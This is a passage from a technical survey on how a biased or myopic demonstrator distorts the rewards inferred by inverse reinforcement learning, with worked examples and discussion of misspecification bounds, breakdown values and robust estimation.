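This is the equation for Q from the introduction, solved for r, so Q is the value of each action under this reward. A Boltzmann-rational chooser with sharpness κ then follows π exactly. With unrestricted rewards, behaviour alone therefore cannot reveal any bias that leaves every action some chance of being chosen.

Econometricians face the same problem when their data and assumptions narrow a parameter only to a set of values. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of that field, distinguishes refutable assumptions, which can leave the set empty if false, from non-refutable ones, which may shrink the set but cannot empty it. With unrestricted rewards, the learner's assumed discount factor of 0.95 is non-refutable.

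### A second question with a shorter delay

The learner can make the bias detectable by asking about another delay. Suppose the same person also chooses between 1 now and the same θ one step later. The person's discount factor of 0.7 makes the later reward seem worth 1.4, and they choose it 69.0 percent of the time. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95, this share implies θ = 1.47, but the share from the three-step question implies θ = 0.80, so no single θ fits both.

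The bias is detectable here only because the learner assumes that the reward has the same value whenever it arrives. If the learner allowed a different θ for each delay, 1.47 and 0.80 would fit perfectly and the bias would again go undetected. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate rewards might limit the harm from a wrong discount factor, and warn that the true reward must remain among the candidates. It does here, since θ = 2 at both delays. Even so, the restriction only reveals that something is wrong and does not lead the learner to 2.

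To keep 95 percent confidence across both questions, the learner can allow each a failure probability of 2.5 percent. With N choices per question, the radius is √(ln 80 / 2N), or about 1.480/√N. The learner keeps a candidate if its predictions lie within that radius of both observed shares.

At the expected shares, 10 choices per question leave θ between 0.39 and 2.04. With 25 choices the range is 0.83 to 1.51, and with 50 it is 1.01 to 1.30. At 100 choices only the values from 1.14 to 1.16 are left, and from 105 choices on, the set is empty. The last value to be excluded is about 1.15, and the shares it predicts are both 14.4 percentage points away from the real ones.

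Random variation can move that point in either direction, but the earlier argument also limits how large the sample can get before the set is empty. With probability at least 95 percent, both observed shares lie within one radius of the real ones. In that case, any θ still in the set must predict both real shares to within two radii. Every θ misses at least one of them by at least 14.4 points, so the set is empty once the radius is below half of that, which happens from 420 choices per question.

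The true value drops out of the set much sooner. At the expected shares it is excluded from 11 choices per question onward, and its exclusion is guaranteed from 42. Between 11 and 104 choices, the learner's set therefore excludes the true value without being empty. The set narrows steadily over this range, so it looks most precise just before it becomes empty.

Econometricians call this spurious precision. Stoye (2020), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, considers a misleadingly small set arguably worse than an empty one. A reader given a range of 1.14 to 1.16 would naturally assume the data were excellent.

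A learner can reject the model before the set becomes empty. At the expected shares, a standard likelihood-ratio test at the 5 percent level would do so from about 23 choices per question, because it uses the sampling distribution more efficiently than Hoeffding's inequality does. But Andrews and Kwon warn in *Misspecified Moment Inequality Models* that specification tests have relatively low power against a range of wrong models, so a model that passes may still be wrong. If the learner had only the three-step question, no test of fit could reject its model at any sample size.

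Some methods never produce an empty set. A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to a fixed list of candidates, and those probabilities always add up to one. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates an agent whose attitude to risk is a weighted mix of three measures of how bad the worst losses are. The true mix is not on the learner's list, and the posterior probability of a similar but wrong mix converges to 1. In the delay example, a Bayesian learner's posterior would converge on a θ of about 1.17, although that value predicts both shares badly.

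### What an empty set tells the learner

An empty set is good evidence that at least one assumption is false. If the model were correct, the true θ would lie in the set at least 95 percent of the time, so the set could be empty at most 5 percent of the time. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* describes a test based on this reasoning, which rejects a model whenever its confidence set is empty.

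The learner still doesn't know which assumption is false. Several different people would produce the same two shares, 34.8 percent at three steps and 69.0 percent at one:

| Possible chooser | θ | Late reward chosen if there is no delay |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, discount factor 0.7, sharpness 2 | 2 | 88% |
| Patient, but believes the reward has a 26% chance of falling through at each step, sharpness 2 | 2 | 88% |
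| Patient, sharpness 13.8 | 1.11 | 83% |
| Hyperbolic discounter, k = 1.09, sharpness 2 | 2.92 | 98% |

The patient person here has a discount factor of 0.95. If they also believe the reward has a 0.737 chance of surviving each step, they multiply its value by 0.95 × 0.737 ≈ 0.7 per step. The myopic person uses the same factor, so no question about delay can distinguish the two. They have the same reward but need different remedies. Someone with a false belief may only need better information. If rewards really do fall through that often, however, the belief is correct and the learner has the wrong transition probabilities.

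A learner that estimates sharpness κ along with θ would never arrive at an empty set, because the pair θ = 1.11 and κ = 13.8 fits both questions exactly. The extra adjustable parameter makes the bias undetectable again. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) constructs a joint confidence set for the reward and temperature (the inverse of sharpness) of players in competitive games. With high probability, the set contains every pair consistent with the observed behaviour under the assumed choice model. That guarantee would not help a learner whose choice model has the wrong discount factor.

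An empty set also doesn't show how to repair the estimate. The learner might drop one question, but the result depends on which one. With 1,000 choices per question, the three-step question alone gives a range of 0.68 to 0.92, and the one-step question alone gives 1.36 to 1.59. Both ranges are narrow, but they do not overlap and neither contains 2. *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (2020) proves a general version of this result for a class of econometric models. When no parameter satisfies all the conditions, different ways of relaxing them can give non-empty sets with no value in common, and a relaxed set can be as small as a single point without providing any information about the true parameter.

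Another response is to aim for the value that violates the conditions least, called a pseudo-true parameter. Stoye constructs an interval that is never empty and covers such a value at the stated confidence level, even if the model is wrong. He adds that the value's practical relevance may be unclear in that case. In the delay example, the corresponding value is the last remaining one, 1.15, which describes neither the person's reward nor their behaviour.

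A better-chosen question would help more than either repair. If the person chooses between 1 and θ with no delay, discounting plays no part, and the choosers with different θ in the table give different answers. A learner that is right about the sharpness could infer θ = 2 from a share of 88 percent. Real tasks rarely separate θ from discounting this cleanly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that for agents that discount hyperbolically or in other non-exponential ways, IRL generally cannot infer enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

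## How much reward error a biased demonstrator causes in gridworlds, Lunar Lander and theory

The example of a person choosing between an early and a late reward had only one unknown value, so a line of algebra gave the error. In a task with many states, it is harder to tell whether a small bias causes a small or a large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this question with proofs, simulated demonstrators and people playing a video game. The learner observes states and actions, and picks the reward parameters that make those actions most probable under its assumed behaviour model. The error is ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖², the squared distance between the inferred parameters θ̃ and the true ones θ\*.

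The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the demonstrator departs from the model. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrator's probability for a choice to the model's, averaged over the demonstrator's choices. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two sets of probabilities match exactly.

They also assume that θ\* is the unique best fit to the observed data under the demonstrator's real policy. A learner with the right model would then make no error at any sample size, so the only error left in the analysis is due to bias, which a floor would have to cover. The numerical examples below and the remarks on the proofs are original except where the text names a source.

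### A tiny departure with a huge error

Theorem 2 is about continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. Take any assumed model, any dataset and any tolerance ε, however small. According to the theorem, some demonstrator stays within ε nats of the model in every state and for every reward, and has the observed actions as their most likely ones, yet causes a squared reward error above half the squared diameter of the parameter space. (The diameter is the largest distance between two candidates.)

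That constant is slightly too large. If θ lies between 0 and 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the true value is at most 0.5 away, so the squared error is at most 0.25. The triangle inequality guarantees only that some candidate lies at least half a diameter from the estimate, so the worst-case squared error is at least a quarter of the squared diameter, which is still disastrous.

The proof constructs a demonstrator to fit the observed actions. It takes a candidate reward far from the learner's estimate as the true one. The demonstrator matches the model exactly, except that under this reward their probability density is much higher in tiny intervals around the observed actions. A learner that maximises likelihood compares densities, which can be very high even when the intervals are so narrow that the demonstrator almost never acts within them. Narrowing the intervals therefore brings the divergence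 below any ε without lowering the density at the observed actions relative to other actions.

Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person chooses one action between 0 and 1. The person should prefer actions near 0 when θ is near 0 and actions near 1 when θ is near 1. Their demonstrator's θ is near 0, but the demonstrator is a billion times as likely as usual to choose an action in a tiny interval around 1. The learner sees the action 1 and infers that θ is near 1.

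Suppose a learner guards against every demonstrator within ε of its model, and keeps any reward that some such demonstrator would make the best fit to the data. The construction works for every candidate reward, so the learner keeps them all. An ambiguity set that is an unstructured ball around the model can therefore be vacuous at any positive radius.

The construction depends on a very unusual dataset, though. The demonstrator hardly ever takes the actions in those intervals, so a fresh sample would almost certainly look like the model's prediction for the true reward. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely in practice. It also wouldn't affect a filter that compares whole distributions by Wasserstein distance, because moving a negligible share of the choices barely changes that distance. With a finite list of actions, a demonstrator can favour the observed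 ones only by taking them noticeably more often.

### When the error stays in proportion to the bias

Theorem 3 gives a more hopeful result:

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) D,

where D is the KL divergence under the true reward, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. If D halves, so does the limit on the squared error.

The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. For every state and action, the logarithm of the action's probability, as a function of θ, must curve downwards by at least c everywhere. With one parameter, this means a second derivative of −c or less. The likelihood then has a single peak and falls away steeply on both sides.

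With unlimited data, the bound has a short proof. The model's log-probability, averaged over the demonstrator's choices, peaks at θ̃. Because of the curvature, it is lower at θ\* by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ\*‖². It is lower by at most D, because even at θ̃ the model fits the demonstrator no better than the demonstrator's own policy does. Therefore (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ D, which gives the theorem. The published proof is longer and drops a term on the grounds that it is a divergence and so cannot be negative. However, the term is not a true divergence, because it is averaged over choices made under a different reward. The short proof avoids this step and needs only the model's curvature, averaged over the states visited.

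Suppose a person chooses between a reward of 0.5 now and a reward of θ three steps later, where the true θ is 1 and the sharpness is 1. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95 and predicts that the person will wait 58.8 percent of the time. The person's actual discount factor is 0.9, so they wait 55.7 percent of the time. The divergence is 0.0020 nats. If θ can range from 0 to 1, then c is about 0.173 and the squared error is at most 0.0234. The learner infers θ = 0.850, a squared error of 0.0224, so the bound is almost exact here.

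The limit on the squared error loosens quickly as the range of candidates grows. If θ can go up to 10, the model puts the probability of waiting close to 1 at the top of the range. The curve is almost flat there, so c falls to about 0.00023. The limit rises to about 18, although neither the person nor the inferred θ has changed.

Log-concavity can also fail altogether. Hong and colleagues explain intuitively that it requires that once an action becomes less attractive as the reward parameter θ rises, it does not become more attractive again. In their counterexample, a walker stands at the centre of a three-by-three grid, and going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best action only when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10. It is worth 9 at both θ = 1 and θ = 9, so the likelihood can have two peaks far apart, and a slight bias could move the estimate from one to the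 other.

### What the limits for myopia and false beliefs are worth

A learner would need a value for D to set a floor using Theorem 3. Hong and colleagues derive bounds on D for two biases. Both bounds assume the maximal causal entropy model, which is similar to the Boltzmann-rational model, but the demonstrator also values randomness in future choices.

Corollary 4 is for false beliefs about what actions do:

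D ≤ 2|A| R_max Δ_P / (1 − γ)².

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward in absolute value, and Δ_P the largest total difference between the believed and the real probabilities of the next state. Corollary 5 is for myopia, where the model has discount factor γ_m and the demonstrator γ_d:

D ≤ 2|A| R_max |γ_m − γ_d| / ((1 − γ_m)(1 − γ_d)).

With two actions, a maximum reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, Corollary 5 bounds the divergence at 4 × 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.1) = 40 nats. The exact divergence for the person who waits 55.7 percent of the time is about 20,000 times smaller. With 40 nats, Theorem 3 limits the squared error in θ to about 460, even though θ lies between 0 and 1.

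The corollary has to hold for every problem with those numbers, including some much worse than this one. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 per step for eight steps and then −1 per step forever, and the other does the reverse. A person with discount factor 0.9 takes the first option 94 percent of the time, while the model gives it a probability of about two in a million, so the divergence at that choice is 12 nats.

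Even so, a floor of 40 nats would admit every possible behaviour. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the model's values for any two actions differ by at most 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40. Every action therefore has a probability of at least about e⁻⁴⁰ under the model, and no demonstrator can diverge from it by more than about 40 nats. For any discount factor below 0.9, the corollary's limit is higher still.

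Corollary 4 gives a weaker bound. With the same two actions, maximum reward and discount factor, its upper bound is 1,600 nats per unit of Δ_P, which reaches 40 nats once the person misjudges a single probability by 1.25 percentage points. The corollaries were meant to show that the divergence goes to zero as the bias does, and they do show this. To set a usable floor, a learner would have to compute or measure the divergence for the specific decision.

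### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

In their 2022 experiments, Hong and colleagues then tested directly whether ordinary biases cause reward errors in proportion to the size of the bias, as in Theorem 3, or sudden large errors, as in Theorem 2.

The first setting is an eight-by-four grid with walls, lava, a goal and a waypoint. Reaching the goal earns a reward of θ, which the learner has to infer. Its true value is 3. The waypoint is often closer but earns only 1, and lava earns nothing. An agent that enters either one cannot leave. The agent moves in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time, and the true discount factor is 0.98. Three versions of the grid, A, B and C, differ in where the waypoint is.

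One demonstrator has an illusion of control. It underestimates how often unintended moves occur, so it heads for the goal even when the route is dangerous and the waypoint is near. Another is myopic and settles for the waypoint too readily. Hong and colleagues varied the strength of each bias, while the learner assumed the demonstrator did not have it.

The world was small enough that they could calculate exactly how often each demonstrator visits each state, without sampling any demonstrations. The errors they found are therefore those that would remain with unlimited data, when a statistical radius has shrunk to zero.

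In all three grids and for both biases, reward error was small when the divergence was small, and it grew less than proportionally as the divergence rose. The divergence also predicted the error better than the size of the false belief did. As the false belief grew, the error rose fastest in Grid A, but so did the divergence.

This agrees with Theorem 3, but the test is weak. The theorem gives an upper bound with slope 2/c, and without a value for c, many different curves would satisfy it. The learner could also choose only among 64 values of θ between 1 and 4. A demonstrator who is too keen on the goal presumably makes the learner overestimate θ, but by at most 1, which would flatten the curve at large biases.

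The grids also technically violate the theorem's condition. A demonstrator trapped in lava gets no reward whatever they do, so their action probabilities don't depend on θ and the curve is flat there. The bound can still hold because the short proof needs curvature only on average.

The second setting is Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad by firing its engines. The unknown parameter is the pad's horizontal position, between 0 and 1. Actions are continuous, so Theorem 2 applies and a catastrophe is possible in principle. One simulated demonstrator misjudges how strongly the engines accelerate the craft and uses too little power to reach the pad. Another has not finished learning the game. Hong and colleagues drew ten datasets of 10,000 observations for each condition and again found that errors tended to be small when divergences were small.

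For the last test, Hong and colleagues collected games from ten people and trained a single policy to imitate them all. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then mixed this cloned policy with a near-optimal one in different proportions and used the mixture as the learner's model. The closer the model came to the cloned policy, the smaller the reward error. The error should vanish when the model is the cloned policy itself, so the intermediate mixtures are more informative, and they showed no sign of a small modelling error causing a large reward error. Because the clone merges ten people, the test cannot show how much the error varies from one person to another.

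*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) tests related mistakes when inferring rewards from a demonstrator who is still finding out which of several options gives the highest reward. In one test, with four options and 2,000 rounds, the learner knew the exact choice probabilities but assumed the wrong variance for the demonstrator's initial beliefs. The error was largest at the start and generally shrank with more observations, presumably because the demonstrator's experience came to outweigh the initial beliefs. When the learner instead used the wrong function to work back from the probabilities, an error remained. Better estimates of the choice probabilities could not have helped, since the learner already knew them exactly.

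*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) considers records that leave out something the demonstrator saw. For example, a doctor may have acted sensibly on a sign that nobody wrote down, and standard IRL may then infer a misleading reward. The paper presents a method for estimating how much could be missing and tests it on simulated navigation, a cancer-treatment simulator and intensive-care data.

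Recent finite-sample error bounds do not always account for demonstrator bias. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds only the errors from estimating the policy and the values within the maximum-entropy model.

### What each standard model tolerates

Skalse and Abate reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about the same problem in a 2023 paper that also assumes unlimited data. They use two criteria for an acceptable answer. The weaker criterion requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. They work out which departures from each standard model meet these criteria whatever the true reward is.

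| Learner's model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrator | No departure allowed | Not guaranteed even without a departure |
| Boltzmann-rational | Best actions must stay the most likely, and every action possible | Only the sharpness may be wrong |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | Only the weight on randomness may be wrong |

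The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates a fair amount of bias under the weaker standard. A bias that makes good choices less frequent leaves the optimal policies intact, as long as it doesn't make a worse action the most likely choice in any state. The mildly myopic chooser in the worked example has this kind of bias, since they still took the better reward most of the time. But the guarantee covers only the environment in which the learner observed the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can guarantee the same optimal policies under new dynamics or a new discount factor, even when the model of the demonstrator is correct.

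They also prove in the 2023 paper that no standard model meets even the weaker standard for all rewards if the learner has the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics. That result requires exact agreement. They expected nearly correct parameters to give similar policies but left the question to later work.

Their 2024 paper measures the distance between rewards with STARC, which first removes differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, then rescales each reward to a standard size and compares what is left. A distance of 0 means two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

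Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, nothing can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned and true rewards (Theorem 4). This holds in every environment where actions can affect what happens next. The proof relies on rewards that cancel under one discount factor but not under another.

Suppose a traveller can go straight to a destination for zero reward, or take a detour with a reward of 91 on the first leg and a penalty of 100 on the second. A traveller with a discount factor of 0.9 values the detour at 91 − 90 = 1 and usually takes it. Under the true discount factor of 0.95, the detour is worth 91 − 95 = −4. A learner that assumes 0.95 will therefore infer from the traveller's choices a reward under which the detour is better. If the traveller's discount factor were 0.949, the same reversal would need a second-leg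 penalty of more than 1,000, which unrestricted rewards allow.

Theorem 5 states the same for wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate's example is a grid that is either firm or slippery. On slippery ground, a step to the right lands straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. The reward is −1 for landing straight right and 2 for landing on either right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. A step to the right therefore earns 1 on average on slippery ground and −1 on firm ground. A demonstrator who wrongly believes that firm ground is slippery will go right, and a learner that assumes the demonstrator's beliefs are correct may infer the opposite of the true reward.

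Both theorems are about guarantees over all possible rewards. A single bad pair of rewards defeats such a guarantee, so the theorems don't show that a typical myopic or mistaken demonstrator causes a large error. Skalse and Abate describe their analysis as worst-case.

Their Theorem 3 shows that, for any continuous model, including the Boltzmann-rational one, and any positive radius, two rewards can rank policies in nearly opposite orders and yet predict behaviour within that radius of each other. The simplest example is a reward and its negative, both so small that the demonstrator acts almost at random. Fixing the overall size of the rewards doesn't help, because reward terms that cancel out can make up the size. A small ball around near-random behaviour will therefore admit nearly opposite rewards, but one around a demonstrator with clear preferences need not, as the walker who stopped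 on 70 percent of evenings showed.

### Why the two groups disagree

They disagree partly because they measure error differently. In the earlier example, a person chooses between 0.5 now and θ three steps later, and acts on a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.95. The learner always infers about 85 percent of the true θ.

| True θ | Inferred θ | Squared error | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
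| 1 | 0.850 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.510 | 0.008 | 1 |

With θ = 1, waiting is better under both the true and the inferred reward, so the STARC distance is zero. With θ = 0.6, waiting is better by only 0.014 under the true reward, and the inferred reward reverses the preference. Hong and colleagues would count the second case as the smaller error, whereas Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible. Following the wrong advice loses only 0.014, but that is the largest possible loss in this choice.

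Skalse and Abate criticise the squared distance because it can be tiny between rewards with opposite rankings and huge between rewards with the same ranking. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may not vary smoothly with their parameters. They avoided measuring performance because they did not want to assume where the learner would use the reward, and because some environments greatly amplify small disagreements.

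The candidate rewards differ too. In each of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner knows everything about the reward except one number. Large rewards that cancel out can't be added, so the pairs behind Theorems 4 and 5 can't arise freely. Skalse and Abate allow any reward. They object that Hong and colleagues' assumption of a unique best-fitting reward fails in most real cases, and that nobody knows when to expect strong log-concavity. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) extends the first objection to every behaviour model.

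The two sets of results are compatible. A biased demonstrator can cause a modest error when the learner is given the form of the reward and the right kind of data, and an unbounded error when it is given neither. For a floor, this means the same bias distance can be harmless in one problem and disastrous in another.

Villin and colleagues' guarantee for biased demonstrators, which has one term that never shrinks, relies instead on restricting the bias. It assumes that the demonstrator acts in every environment as if pursuing the same slightly wrong reward. This assumption fits someone slightly mistaken about the goal but not the myopic chooser, because the chooser's answers at the two delays implied different values of the late reward.

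### When the learner is wrong about the options

A learner can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheap ones infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

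The experiment simulated demonstrators in four gridworlds, each 20 squares by 20, with lava and a goal. The demonstrator picked the best route from one set, and the robot interpreted the pick as coming from a different set of routes. Regret here is the reward the robot loses by acting on the belief it formed this way instead of the belief it would have formed with the right set. Each row of the table averages 24 trials.

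| Robot's assumed set | Includes the best route | Demonstrator could take the best route | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | Yes | −0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | No | 2.059 |

A robot becomes overconfident if it assumes the demonstrator had fewer options than they did, and underconfident if it assumes they had more. When the best route is in both the assumed and actual sets of options, swapping the two sets exactly reverses the effect on regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if either set is equally likely to be the actual one and the demonstrator would make the same choice from both.

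The worst results came from partly overlapping sets, where the demonstrator's pick can be the best of a few bad routes but the worst in the robot's set. The robot then infers that the demonstrator wants long walks through lava, the opposite of the truth. The mean regret of 2.059 depends heavily on a few such cases, including one of 24.7, and the median regret was zero for every kind of error. A ball around the observed behaviour makes the same allowance in every direction, so it can't distinguish harmless errors from those that reverse the inferred preference.

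Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming a larger set of options, but their most realistic example shows that this can fail. The demonstrator considers only routes that end at the goal, perhaps because "goal" sounds like the place to stop, and so has to walk through lava. The robot assumes a larger set, which contains all those routes and a better one that avoids the lava. It infers a badly wrong reward, with a regret of 0.666.

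## A margin that does not shrink: fixed limits on how biased a demonstrator may be

A floor is the simpler of the two repairs. The learner has to decide how large the bias might be, but doesn't need a theory of where it comes from. It can measure the bias as the distance between the demonstrator's behaviour and the behaviour the true reward implies, or as the amount of reward the demonstrator gives up. The reason for keeping the floor separate from the statistical radius also applies to Bayesian learners. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) treats misspecification separately because a posterior can concentrate and still leave a persistent error when the model is wrong. The worked numbers below are again original calculations, except where a source is named.

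### A floor on distance

The learner can add a fixed floor to the statistical radius, much as Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues add ε0 for measurement noise. If this floor is at least as large as the bias distance, it restores coverage of the behaviour that the true reward implies at any sample size, but the larger ball also admits other rewards.

The strongly myopic person with the three-step question waits 34.8 percent of the time, although the true θ of 2 implies 80.7 percent. A floor of 0.459 is just large enough to readmit θ = 2. With unlimited data, the set then covers waiting shares from 0 to 80.7 percent and admits every θ from 0 to 2. Some of these values of θ make waiting clearly better and others make the late reward worthless, so the set gives no guidance on whether to wait.

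Other numbers would give the same outcome. If a bias makes someone take the worse of two options more than half the time, the real share and the implied share lie on opposite sides of one half. Any interval that contains both also contains one half, where the two options are equally good. Any distance floor that covers such a bias therefore leaves open which option is better.

The mildly myopic person, who waits 71.4 percent of the time, is an easier case. A floor of 0.093 covers the true reward and leaves θ between 1.46 and 2. Every value in that range makes a three-step wait worthwhile, as well as any wait of up to seven steps for the same reward. The exact value matters only for waits of eight to 13 steps. But a learner with no floor would have inferred θ = 1.70 and also given the right advice about three steps.

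So with the floor, the learner keeps a correct answer in one case and withdraws a wrong one in the other. Withdrawing a wrong answer is still useful, because a learner that has not settled on an answer can ask the person or collect a different kind of evidence, whereas a learner with a narrow set around θ = 0.80 has no reason to.

### Why the cautious estimate is indifference

Suppose the learner must pick a single reward and scores each candidate by log loss, which is −log p when the person takes an action that has probability p under that candidate. The learner picks the candidate with the smallest worst-case loss over the set from 0 to 80.7 percent.

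| Candidate θ | Predicted share waiting | Worst share in the set | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 34.8% | 80.7% | 0.93 |
| 1.17 | 50% | any | 0.69 |
| 2 | 80.7% | 0% | 1.64 |

The estimate is θ = 1.17, at which the person is indifferent between the options. A prediction of one half has a loss of log 2 whatever the person does, and any other prediction has a higher loss for some share in the set. The true reward passes the filter but has the worst score in the table. The estimate is 1.17 at every floor of 0.152 or more, so raising the floor further can't move it closer to 2.

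Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, explain this pull towards randomness in general. In their game, the learner picks a policy and an adversary picks the demonstrator's policy, subject to constraints from the data. Usually, the adversary's policy must match the demonstrations on average features, such as a car's speed or its distance from the next car. With log loss, the learner's best strategy is exactly maximum-entropy IRL (their Theorem 1), which makes each route's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. For other losses, the adversary's best strategy maximises a generalised entropy, a measure of unpredictability that depends on the loss.

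A standard IRL method therefore already solves a worst-case problem, but its ambiguity set has no radius. In the delay question, the only feature is whether the person waits, so matching its average allows only one waiting share, 34.8 percent, from which the learner infers θ = 0.80. A floor relaxes the match, and the solution moves to the most random behaviour the set allows.

The pull towards indifference can move the estimate away from the true value of θ, which is 2. For the mildly myopic person, the most random share within the floor of 0.093 is 62.2 percent, which corresponds to θ = 1.46, whereas the estimate without a floor was 1.70. The pull helps only when bias has pushed the estimate past indifference, as myopia happened to do for the strongly myopic person.

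The driving experiments by Bashiri and colleagues show where this kind of robustness works. They trained several methods on a simulated three-lane highway, using demonstrations from a stochastic maximum-entropy policy, in effect noisy samples of good driving. Their method performed very well, while two older ones got worse as the number of examples grew. They attribute the decline to the demonstrations being suboptimal, which became more apparent with more data. But the drivers' errors were random, with no shared direction like the one myopia produces.

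### The smallest floor that overturns a conclusion

A learner that doesn't know the bias distance can instead start with a conclusion and find the smallest floor at which the set no longer supports it. This floor is the conclusion's breakdown value. The breakdown values below are for the strongly myopic person and unlimited data.

| Conclusion | True? | Fails if the share could be | Breakdown value |
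|---|---|---|---|
| The late reward is smaller than the early one (θ < 1) | No | 42.9% | 0.081 |
| Waiting three steps is not worthwhile (θ < 1.17) | No | 50% | 0.152 |
| The late reward has some value (θ > 0) | Yes | 11.9% | 0.229 |
| The late reward is less than twice the early one (θ < 2) | No | 80.7% | 0.459 |

The learner can calculate the last column from behaviour and its assumed model, without knowing the true reward. With a finite sample, it should report a lower limit. If it sees a share of 34.8 percent in 1,000 choices, the breakdown value for the conclusion about waiting is at least 0.113 with 95 percent confidence, by the one-sided Hoeffding inequality.

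Econometricians use the same idea to show how much a finding depends on assumptions they cannot test. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, trace it to an "identification breakdown point" that Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski introduced in 1995. They extend it to two assumptions at once, which turns the breakdown point into a curve. The conclusion holds below the curve, and the evidence is inconclusive above it. They too report a one-sided lower band, because they want to know which relaxations of the assumptions are safe.

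Masten and Poirier's example is the effect of child soldiering on wages in northern Uganda, where they consider failures of two assumptions. Random assignment means that who became a soldier was unrelated to what they could otherwise have earned. Rank invariance means that soldiering would not change anyone's place in the order of earnings. They find that sufficiently weak conclusions are robust to failures of both assumptions, while some stronger ones are fairly robust to failures of rank invariance but not necessarily to failures of random assignment.

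The delay example has a second assumption too, the choice sharpness κ. If the learner is unsure of κ, the conclusion that θ is below 1 has this frontier:

| Assumed sharpness κ | Breakdown value for "θ < 1" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.116 |
| 2 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.013 |
| Above 4.40 | Fails without any floor |

The conclusion about waiting has a breakdown value of 0.152 at every κ, because an indifferent person chooses each option half the time however sharp their choices are. For a learner that allows for errors in both assumptions, the conclusion about waiting, though false, is therefore more robust than the conclusion about θ.

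A conclusion is safe only if its breakdown value exceeds the bias distance, and the learner cannot infer that distance from the breakdown value. The mildly myopic person's choices support the correct conclusion, that waiting is worthwhile, with a breakdown value of 0.214, while the strongly myopic person's choices support the opposite conclusion with a value of 0.152. The learner cannot tell from these two similar numbers which conclusion to trust. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019), from the same econometric literature, concerns counterfactuals, which are situations that nobody observes. How the person would act without myopia is a counterfactual in this sense.

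### Letting a fixed share of the data be wrong

Robust statistics has another way to write a fixed margin. Instead of saying that the whole distribution may be slightly off, the learner assumes that most observations are clean and that a fixed share α could be anything. This contamination model goes back to Peter Huber. For data that fall into categories, *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* (2024) uses a version that Ruckstuhl and Welsh proposed in 2001. For a person who either waits or doesn't, it becomes

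observed share = (1 − α) × clean share + α × h,

where h is the unknown share of waiting among contaminated choices. The paper keeps α below one half.

Covering the strongly myopic person requires a clean share of 80.7 percent when the observed share is 34.8 percent, so α must be at least 0.569 even if every contaminated choice is an early one. That exceeds the model's usual limit, and a learner that used it would have to allow every clean share from 0 to 80.7 percent. For the mildly myopic person, α = 0.115 is enough and leaves θ between 1.60 and 2, a slightly tighter range than the distance floor gave.

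Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, use a more adversarial model, in which corruption may depend on what the clean observation would have been and so can be confined to the choices it would change. They prove that if the corrupted share is below α, the possible clean distributions are exactly those within α of the observed one, measured by the share of observations that must change (Theorem 2.1, here without its allowance for noise). With two options, this is the same set as a distance floor of α. Covering the strongly myopic person then requires an α just over 0.459, because 45.9 percent of choices would have to switch from waiting to not waiting.

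The same distorted values lie behind every choice, so all the choices come from one distribution and none is individually clean or corrupted. A contamination set can still cover the bias, because coverage depends only on how far the shares have moved. But outlier removal, the other standard use of the contamination model, will fail because there are no bad records to find. A method that treated the majority as correct would discard the late choices and end up further from the truth.

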